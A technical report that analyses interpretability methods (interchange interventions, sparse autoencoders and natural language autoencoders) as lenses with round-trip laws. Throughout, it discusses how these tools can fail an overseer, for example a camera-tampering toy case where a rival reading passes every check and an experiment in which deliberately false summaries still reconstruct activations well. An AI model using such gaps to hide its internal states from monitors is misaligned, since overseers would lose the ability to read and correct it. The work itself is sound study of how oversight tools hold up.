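A small network adapted from Geiger and colleagues shows how this works. Given two pairs of bits, its task is to say whether the pairs both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately for a match, then answers yes if the two results are equal. For each pair (x₁, x₂), the network has two hidden units, which hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ with negative values replaced by 0. Both units are therefore 0 exactly when the bits match. Let a and b be the sums of the units for the two pairs. The output is |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), again with negative values replaced by 0, and an output of 0 means yes.

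| Run | Units for first pair | Units for second pair | Output | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source: (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base with the source's first-pair units | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

In the last row, the algorithm receives "first pair differs" from the source and keeps "second pair differs" from the base, so it predicts yes, which is also the network's answer. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after corresponding swaps. For this network, the answers match on all 256 pairs, so the accuracy is 100 percent.

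Trained networks are rarely this neatly organized. In earlier work, Geiger and others could not match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but they found a match after rotating the space of hidden states. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, trains an invertible function φ, the *alignment map*. It applies φ to the hidden states of both runs, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to a hidden state. Training adjusts φ until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

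In lens terms (this report's own reading), the swapped coordinates are the view and the remaining coordinates are the complement. The get function reads the view's coordinates from φ(s), and put replaces them and applies φ⁻¹. This lens is very well-behaved for every invertible φ. The lens laws therefore place no constraint on φ beyond invertibility, and all the evidence for a particular φ has to come from how the network behaves after a swap.

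### When every network matches every algorithm

This evidence is weak if φ can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then match any network perfectly on interchange interventions, under five assumptions:

- The set of inputs is countable, as the set of finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
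- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to assign a neuron to each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. For example, the second holds with probability 1 in a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) whose weights are random real numbers.

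The proof works because φ can carry out the algorithm itself, largely regardless of how the network computes. Every hidden state identifies its input, so φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable, store its value in one coordinate and keep the other information in the rest. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

The experiments show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used a larger version of the same–different task, with four vectors instead of four bits, and a three-layer network that was more than 99 percent accurate. With linear maps, accuracy under swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in usable form there. But nonlinear maps gave near-maximum accuracy in every layer, and the most complex one reached over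 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

In another experiment, a network had to check whether three pairs of vectors matched and combine the results. Two logically equivalent algorithms can do this in different orders. The researchers trained the network to use one of them, so they knew which one it used. At the relevant layer, linear maps matched that algorithm perfectly and the other only about 75 percent of the time. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

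The effect also appeared in language models. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then reports that Kristi gave something to someone, a competent model continues with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable that records the order of the names. Of four Pythia models, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly followed that model's performance during training.

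The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable map. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map. A nonlinear map trained on 1,280,000 examples did not exceed 55 percent accuracy even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99 percent on its training examples, which looks like memorization.

The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss information a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps can find almost anything. There is no principled rule for how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

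### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. If a linear function can read a variable, later layers can probably use it easily, so a linear match is better evidence that the network uses the variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by defining representations with linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. It also notes that two given models can be aligned in more than one way.

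But simple maps can be misleading too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's state space, one along which movement changes the output and another that only distinguishes inputs. They imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add a neuron that records the subject's gender but affects nothing. An alignment map can still make it look as if gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

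For example, let g be −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and let n be negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1). A 45-degree rotation lets us swap g + n while keeping n − g. For "the man", the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. Replacing that sum with the 2 from "the woman" gives g = 0 and n = 2, so the model produces a plural verb. This is the result we would expect if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs, but it has no such rule and never uses g.

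The researchers found this false rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They found a more plausible spurious variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy. The proposed variable was the carried 1. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps with the learned map reliably produced such changes. Rotations alone had failed to find the variable.

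However, when the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, the model's score on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the average score at 99.12 percent. The model seems to have hardly relied on the supposed carry. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, since networks can compensate for missing parts, and the model may represent the real carry nonlinearly.

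*Parasite Features* also offers a geometric check. For genuine number agreement, unmodified inputs already lie in the region that produces their verb form. For the parasites, the direction that separates the inputs is perpendicular to the one that changes the output. This check and the removal test add evidence beyond a high swap score. Restricting the map further does not fully solve the problem, because *Parasite Features* proves that even pure rotations can find parasites under stricter conditions.

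### Requiring the map to generalize

A different reply is to test φ on inputs unlike the ones used to find it. Geiger and colleagues compare the result about unrestricted maps to older arguments by Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system implements any program. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, since the map gives control over the network in principle. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the same–different algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

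The language-model experiment supports this reply. In the original split, the training and test sentences were different but shared names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model, so the earlier perfect score on that model had depended on names seen in training. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

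An overseer would have to test the translation on new cases that include tampered cameras or real repairs of them. Generalizing to new names, rooms or cats would not be enough, because the rival reading can match the honest one on every swap between untampered states.

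## What normalization throws away

Few practical translations return exactly what went in. A program that reads a bibliography file and writes it back may change the spacing or the order of the fields, and most users would still consider the round trip a success. *Quotient Lenses* (Foster, Pilkiewicz and Pierce, 2008) extends the lens laws to such cases. A quotient lens has the usual get, put and create functions, along with a rule for which sources count as the same and a rule for which views do. With ∼ standing for "counts as the same as", its round-trip laws are

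put(s, get(s)) ∼ s

get(put(s, v)) ∼ v

get(create(v)) ∼ v

Equivalent sources must also have equivalent views, and put and create must give equivalent results for equivalent inputs.

Suppose a database of composers has a text view with entries such as "Jean Sibelius, 1865-1956", and users may break a line after the comma. Plain PutGet requires that users read back exactly what they wrote, so the layouts with and without the line break would have to produce different databases. The database would have to store the line break somewhere, perhaps inside the composer's name. If the two layouts count as the same view, the database doesn't need to store it.

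The part of a quotient lens that normalizes is a *canonizer*, a pair of functions. The function canonize takes each item to a standard representative, and choose takes a representative back to some item that it could stand for. They must satisfy a single law, ReCanonize:

canonize(choose(b)) ∼ b

No law covers the opposite trip, from an item to its representative and back, so a canonizer may discard any information that distinguishes the items it merges. A canonizer for bibliography entries might sort the fields, which reduces the 120 possible orders of five fields to one. Foster and colleagues suggest that a sorting canonizer could also accept entries with repeated or missing fields, discard the extras and fill the gaps with defaults. If an entry listed two authors in separate fields, this canonizer would delete one author and still satisfy ReCanonize.

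The guarantee is therefore only as good as the claim that the merged items do not differ in any way that matters, and the laws do not test that claim. Suppose someone declares two states of the twelve-state world equivalent whenever the camera shows the same picture. There are then two classes of six states, and each class contains three states with a cat and three without. The rival reading, *cat XOR tampered*, satisfies every law. Its create function even recovers all 12 states up to equivalence, although it recovers only two of them exactly. The honest reading fails, because it gives different answers for states that count as the same. (This calculation and the other toy examples below are original to this report.)

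When two quotient lenses are chained, the first may treat *a* and *b* as the same and always return *a*, while the second distinguishes them. A user who writes *b* may then read back *a*. Foster and colleagues therefore allow two lenses to be chained only if both use the same equivalence where they meet. They also record each lens's equivalences in its type, so that a programmer can see which differences it ignores.

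Tools that translate activations also treat some distinct items as equivalent, but this equivalence is usually implicit in a scaling step or a scoring rule. Describing these steps and rules as quotients is this report's interpretation.

### The length of an activation

Natural language autoencoders scale every activation to unit length, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did for stability. Two activations that point in the same direction then count as the same, even if one is ten times as long. The verbalizer receives every activation at the same fixed length, so it cannot describe the original length in its text.

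Gemma-3-27B has rare activations that are far longer than the rest, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues originally adjusted the verbalizer's reward to handle the very large errors these produced. Scaling activations to unit length made the adjustment unnecessary for that purpose, but it also removed any information the unusual lengths might carry.

When the researchers put a reconstruction into the running model, they had to restore its length, so they used that of the activation it replaced. In lens terms, this turns create into a put function, with the length as its complement. If the model then behaves as expected, that is only partly due to the text, because the length came from the original activation.

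### Texts with the same average

Squared-error scoring merges texts as well as activations. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, derive exactly what it ignores. Let H be a unit-length activation and u the reconstructor's unit-length guess. Since both have length 1, the squared distance between them is

‖H − u‖² = ‖H‖² + ‖u‖² − 2 H·u = 2 − 2 H·u

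A text z is usually compatible with many activations. Let μ be their average, weighted by how likely each is given z. The expected loss is then 2 − 2 μ·u. The product μ·u is largest when u points in the same direction as μ, where it equals the length of μ, so

minimum loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Even with a perfect reconstructor, the loss therefore depends on the text only through the average of the activations compatible with that text. A more informative text gets no extra reward if it leaves this average unchanged.

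Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to be any of four unit directions, which we call east, west, north and south. In the table, we add two texts to their example for comparison.

| Text | Average μ | Information (bits) | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| "East or west" | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| "East or north" | (½, ½) | 1 | 0.586 |
| "East" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |

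"East or west" and "east or north" each rule out half the candidates, but only "east or north" lowers the loss. East and west cancel, so a reconstructor given "east or west" can do no better than one given no information. Something similar could happen if a model represented "the camera is sound" and "the camera is compromised" as opposite directions. A text that correctly reported that the model had reached a conclusion about the camera, without saying which, might lower the loss little or not at all. Exact cancellation is probably rare in real activations, since two states about the same topic are likely to share other components.

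Lek and colleagues propose giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text. In their example, the true activation is (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), about as close to north as to east. Without a text, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "east or west" rules out north and moves the estimate to about (0.91, 0), with an error of 0.008. When they add up the text's benefit over a wide range of noise levels, the total is about log 2, which corresponds to the one bit of information the text carries. Their Flow-NLA method trains verbalizers with a reward of this kind.

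### Directions with little variance

FVE sums squared errors over all directions, so each direction counts in proportion to its variance. If a direction carries 0.1 percent of the variance, a reconstruction can omit it and still have an FVE of 0.999.

This problem is especially clear in *sparse autoencoders*, which describe each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many language models have *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions in the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can make a single direction account for up to 99.9 percent of the variance. If that direction's share is w, and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

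unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. The overall score understated that error by a factor of about 890.

The choice of normalization affects how much the score hides. OpenAI's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 center and rescale each activation before encoding it. For one of these autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall figure on the original activations, but only 1.03 times after rescaling. Discarding an activation's length can therefore make the score more informative about the rest of the activation.

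Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant component before training and add it back to the output. In lens terms, they keep that component as a complement, so the autoencoder doesn't have to represent it. This reduced the error in the other directions by 0.8 to 33.9 percent, depending on the model.

Rare facts have the same problem, even if their effect is large. Suppose tampering shifts a unit-length activation by 0.5 in a direction of its own, but occurs in only 1 of 1,000 cases. The variance in that direction is 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.5², or about 0.00025. If the total variance is 1, a translator that never mentions tampering loses only about 0.00025 of FVE. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so they left roughly a thousand times as much variance unexplained.

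### Different words for the same thing

People comparing two descriptions usually treat paraphrases as the same, which can discard wording that a model's state depends on. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that it had already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". "Bunny" would be a fair paraphrase of "rabbit" in most descriptions, but it would misdescribe this plan because it doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

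A loose test for paraphrase can discard differences in meaning as well as wording. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same words and topic, but the lender is different. Lek and colleagues use such pairs to check whether explanations carry specific information or only indicate the topic.

It may also be unclear which phrasings are equivalent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations and found that simple rewordings shifted the models' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. In one example, the original question was why the assistant had given its answer, and the reworded one was whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The two are similar, but the second suggests an answer. Someone who averaged over them would treat that suggestion as irrelevant.

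### Whether model states have a standard form

Normalizing a bibliography is easy because people can agree on an order for the fields. For activations, the most natural candidate for a standard form is a list of the features they contain. This would work well if everyone who analyzed the activations broke them down into the same basic features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

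To test completeness, researchers took features from larger sparse autoencoders and inserted them into smaller ones. Some features duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved the reconstructions, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

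Training for sparsity can produce these compound features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for each combination, including "blue square". The larger dictionary uses one feature where the smaller uses two, so training for sparsity favors it, although it adds no information. The blue square therefore has two reasonable standard forms. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

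Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries trained on the same data from Llama-3-8B, with different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, the most important features were often the least reproducible. Of the 50 GPT-2 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

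The dominant direction explains much of this. Suppose it is the horizontal axis, and an autoencoder has to reconstruct the component (2, 0). It could use one feature, (1, 0), with a weight of 2, or two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with weights of 1.25 each, since their vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and many other pairs would also work, so different runs can learn different features. These features also look important, because deleting one of the pair leaves the other's vertical part uncancelled.

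The single feature has a total weight of 2 and the pair has 2.5, so a penalty on total weight favors the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. A tie-breaking rule can therefore give the most important features a standard form, much as sorting gives fields a standard order. But even when Delisle and Tan dealt with the dominant direction separately, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred.

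A standard form may exist at the coarser level of subspaces. Delisle and Tan also cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by features largely recur even when the individual features do not. If so, two runs may place the same information in the same region of the state space but divide that region along different axes. An overseer who finds no "camera tampering" feature in one dictionary therefore has weak evidence that the model doesn't represent tampering.

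### Swapping states that count as the same

A direct way to test a normalization is to take two items it merges, replace one with the other inside the running model, and see whether the model's behavior changes. This is an interchange intervention in which the predicted result is always no change.

The usual test for reconstructions is similar. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces all the activations at one layer with their reconstructions and runs the rest of the model. One score measures how well the model then predicts the actual next word, where 1 means no loss of accuracy and 0 means the reconstructions do no better than the average activation. A second score, which is stricter, measures the divergence between the model's full set of next-word probabilities before and after the replacement. If the actual next word is "cat", and the replacement leaves its probability at 0.5 but moves a probability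 of 0.4 from "dog" to "fish", only the second score reflects the change.

Squared error gives the same score to all reconstructions at the same distance from the original activation, even if they affect the model's output differently. An experiment on GPT-2 small compared sparse autoencoder reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance. For the main activations that pass from layer to layer, the reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. One possible explanation is that random errors fall mostly in directions the model doesn't use, while the autoencoder's errors affect directions it does use.

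Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, ran a similar test for length. They changed the length of activations in the language model Pythia-410M but not their direction, and compared the effect with that of random rotations that moved the activations the same distance. They applied the changes at every position in the text and in eight middle layers. The activations typically had lengths of 15 to 25. They measured the model's prediction loss and how often it preferred a grammatical sentence such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs". The unmodified model did so 89.5 percent of the time.

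| Distance moved | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Grammar accuracy, length changed | Grammar accuracy, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

In this model, changing an activation's length raises prediction loss much less than changing its direction does, but it can harm subject-verb agreement much more. At a distance of 5, changing the length lowered grammar accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while changing the direction lowered it by 1.6. The results differ in TinyLlama, which rescales its activations by a different method. There, small changes in length raised prediction loss about five times as much as rotations did.

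These changes were larger and more widespread than the errors a translator of a single activation would cause. The GPT-2 small experiment included a milder version, which kept each activation's direction but replaced its length with that of its reconstruction. This had almost no effect on next-word probabilities, so small errors in length at one layer may be safe to ignore for ordinary prediction. But Vardhan and Teja's results are a good reason to test other behavior before discarding length altogether.

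The choice of behavior matters even more for concepts such as "cat". Suppose the toy model's only output is its prediction of the camera's picture. If we replace a state that has a cat and a working camera with one that has no cat and a tampered camera, the prediction stays the same. The same is true of every other swap between states that produce the same picture, so the equivalence that merges real cats with fake ones passes the test. To detect the difference, an overseer would need an output that depends on the cat itself, such as the model's prediction of what a visitor to the room would find.

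## Natural language autoencoders: from activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that learn by translating activations into text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. They make two copies of the target, the language model whose activations they want to read, and leave the target itself unchanged. One copy becomes the activation verbalizer (AV), which turns an activation into text, and the other becomes the activation reconstructor (AR), which turns that text back into an activation.

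A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector, include a placeholder token in the prompt, and replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. It picks words at random according to their probabilities, so one activation can produce different texts. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, which in the Claude models was about two-thirds of the way through. It receives the text but not the original activation. A learned linear map plus a constant turns its internal state at the last token into the reconstructed activation.

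Training tries to make the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction small:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h ranges over activations from a large body of text, and z over the texts that the verbalizer writes for h. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

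A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. FVE can be low even when cosine similarity is high. Suppose the original and the reconstruction both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the activations average to zero, the FVE is 0.6. But if they share a common component, so that h̄ has a squared length of 0.5, guessing the average leaves a mean squared error of 0.5, and the same reconstruction has an FVE of 0.2.

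### From borrowed summaries to reconstruction

Plain copies of the target make a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at each cut, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. For a text about Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote in its summary that the name of the dynasty needed completing and that the formal chronicle style would continue. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

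The two models then train together. At each step, the verbalizer writes texts for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor takes a regression step to better predict the original activations from those texts. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through randomly sampled words. For the open models, it writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. If four texts lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the one with error 0.3 and less likely to write the one with error 0.5.

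In early experiments without a warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as their FVE rose. With the warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it, the texts kept even the layout of Opus's summaries. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount, and the final NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

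*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes several experiments that corrupt the starting summaries to see how much of the finished text comes from them, using NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. In one, every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Joint training removed the sentence within 100 iterations. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help tell them apart, and it used up space in a text of at most 150 tokens.

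In another attempt, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. The NLA trained on them reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a control trained on normal summaries, though 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. This comes close to a real case of Denamganaï's relabelling, in which the two halves share a code that misleads everyone else. However, the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the input correctly, and an NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which covers that last word, reached 0.67. The small true part of the false summaries may therefore account for most of the 0.68.

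Longer training doesn't improve everything either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), every test score, averaged over 12 runs on Qwen3-8B, rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible technique for a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which contribute more to reconstruction may replace these.

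### An independent version, and tools with no way back

Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev's version also uses a supervised warm-up, reinforcement learning on reconstruction and a penalty for drifting from ordinary language. It compresses an activation from the middle of Qwen3-8B into 128 tokens, then reconstructs the activation with a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

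Chalnev translated 1,000 activations into text and back. In 95.7 percent of cases, the original nearest to the result was the right one. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, though, and a few topical words can supply that. A more demanding test used multiplication problems. When the answer had two digits, a simple linear classifier could read the first digit from the activation every time, but the text contained that digit in 52 percent of cases and never gave the exact answer. Chalnev concluded that the texts are mostly guesses about the words surrounding the activation.

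Earlier tools don't translate text back into activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* presents language models that take in activations and answer arbitrary questions about them. One use was to find the secret word in a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints about a word without saying it. The oracles learn from questions with known answers, such as questions about the contents of a hidden system prompt, so people can't write training answers for kinds of activations whose contents they don't know.

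The question put to an oracle also steers its answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this unprompted mention is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, because the question itself supplies the idea. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that many of the oracles' apparent successes may come from decoding nearby text and paraphrasing it. Chalnev found the same tendency in a system that also reconstructs the activation from the text, so reconstruction doesn't eliminate it.

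In lens terms, each question to an oracle defines its own get function. There is no put function to turn an answer back into an activation, so the round-trip laws cannot be tested.

### The two halves as a lens

An NLA has more of the parts of a lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use lens theory. The analysis here, including the derivations and small numerical examples, is this report's own.

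If the activation h is the source and the text is the view, the verbalizer is get and the reconstructor, as before, is create. Training rewards create(get(h)) ≈ h. If put ignores the old source and returns AR(z′), perfect reconstruction is the same as StrongGetPut, the law that requires the view to contain all the information in the source. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstruction fails to recover 30 percent of the variance.

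The objective doesn't reward the opposite trip, from text to activation to text. An NLA could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still turn an overseer's sentence into an activation that the verbalizer describes differently. Nakano's doubling lens, which recovers every source but can't return an odd view, has the same gap.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a way to write. They take the verbalizer's text z for an activation h, edit it to get z′, reconstruct both, and add the difference to h. Leaving out a scaling step for now, this gives a second put function:

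put(h, z′) = h + AR(z′) − AR(z)

If the text is unchanged, the two reconstructions cancel and h comes back exactly, so GetPut holds. It holds however bad the reconstructor is, and therefore says nothing about the quality of the translation. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the part of h that the text missed:

put(h, z′) = AR(z′) + (h − AR(z))

The bracket is the residue, and the edit carries it along unchanged. It plays the part of the complement in an ordinary lens.

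PutPut takes more work. Let h₁ be the activation after writing z′, and let z₁ be the text that the verbalizer gives for h₁. Writing a further text z″ into h₁ gives

h₁ + AR(z″) − AR(z₁) = h + AR(z″) − AR(z) + (AR(z′) − AR(z₁))

Writing z″ directly into h gives the same expression without the last bracket. PutPut therefore holds if z₁ = z′, which is PutGet. It also holds under the slightly weaker condition that z₁ and z′ have the same reconstruction, as two paraphrases might.

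| | Replace h with AR(z′) | Add AR(z′) − AR(z) to h |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | lost | carried along |
| GetPut | needs perfect reconstruction | always holds for the same z |
| PutGet | AR(z′) must read back as z′ | AR(z′) plus the residue must read back as z′ |
| PutPut | always holds | needs AR(z₁) = AR(z′) |
| StrongGetPut | needs perfect reconstruction | holds only between activations with the same residue |

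The residue can cause trouble, though both edits in this two-coordinate example work. Suppose the reconstructor turns "rabbit" into (1, 0) and "mouse" into (−1, 0), while the verbalizer writes "rabbit" if the coordinates have a positive sum and "mouse" otherwise. The activation (0.9, 0.4) reads as "rabbit" and has a residue of (−0.1, 0.4). Changing the text to "mouse" and adding the residue back gives (−1.1, 0.4), which reads as "mouse". Changing the text back to "rabbit" in the same way restores (0.9, 0.4).

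If the activation instead starts at (0.9, 1.5), writing "mouse" changes it to (−1.1, 1.5). The sum is still positive, so the verbalizer still writes "rabbit" and PutGet fails. If the overseer then tries to undo the edit by writing "rabbit", the text already matches, so nothing changes and the original activation is lost. In this example, both words come back unchanged when converted from text to activation and back, so testing only that round trip would not have revealed the problem.

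### Where the laws weaken in practice

The verbalizer samples its words at random, so `get` is a distribution over texts rather than a function. GetPut holds exactly only if the same sampled text is used as both the original and the unedited version. If a new text is sampled for the second reconstruction, the two texts will usually differ, and h will change even though nobody edited anything.

The scaling step matters more. Writing Δ for AR(z′) − AR(z), the formula that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues actually use is

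h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. An unchanged text makes Δ zero, and the formula then divides by zero. One can declare that h stays put in that case, which rescues GetPut. But a trivial edit that barely changes the reconstruction still moves h just as far as a major one, because only the direction of Δ counts.

Rescaling also breaks PutPut even when every text is read back perfectly. Suppose h has length 1, α is 0.5, and the edit points at right angles to h. The edited activation has length √1.25 ≈ 1.118. Undoing the edit then subtracts a step of 0.5 × 1.118 ≈ 0.559, but the first step was 0.5, so the result misses h by 0.059.

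### The trip nobody has measured

No one appears to have published a measurement of the trip from text to activation and back to text. Chalnev lists this "backward cycle" as an idea for training, but notes that there is no ready supply of texts that resemble descriptions of activations, and that using the decoder's own texts would be circular.

The obstacle is smaller for testing than for training, because edited explanations can supply the texts. Someone could change "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, reconstruct an activation from it, verbalize that activation many times, and count how often each animal appears. Repeating this with the residue added would test the put function that people use. The test should check PutGet up to sameness of meaning, as in a quotient lens, because paraphrasing an explanation changes its reconstruction only a little. Many texts therefore lead to nearly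 the same activation, and the verbalizer can't return them all word for word.

In the nearest existing test, Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether the NLA's text named the concept. The vectors came from contrasting prompts, not from the reconstructor, so the experiment tests "get", the step from activation to text, after a change whose meaning is known in advance. An NLA trained on layer 24 named the concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than from those at layer 24.

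Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once improved the result, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. The round trip therefore covers only a small part of the input. Bazzani and Mossing note that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from other layers if it doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

### Changing a rhyme and a reward

The first edit experiment used the couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to plan the rhyme "rabbit" after a line ending in "grab it". In the explanation of the activation at the line break, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the rescaled difference to the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers.

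They put the success rate at roughly half. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and fewer than 80 percent ended in either word. Also, putting the word "mouse" into a text might make the model more likely to output "mouse", whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, keeping only the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The replacement discards the residue, so a "rabbit" left in that activation's residue can't explain the failure on Opus. If the reconstruction encoded "mouse", the "rabbit" plan must have survived at another layer or position. One activation is only a small part of a model's state, so a lawful write to it need not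 change what the model does.

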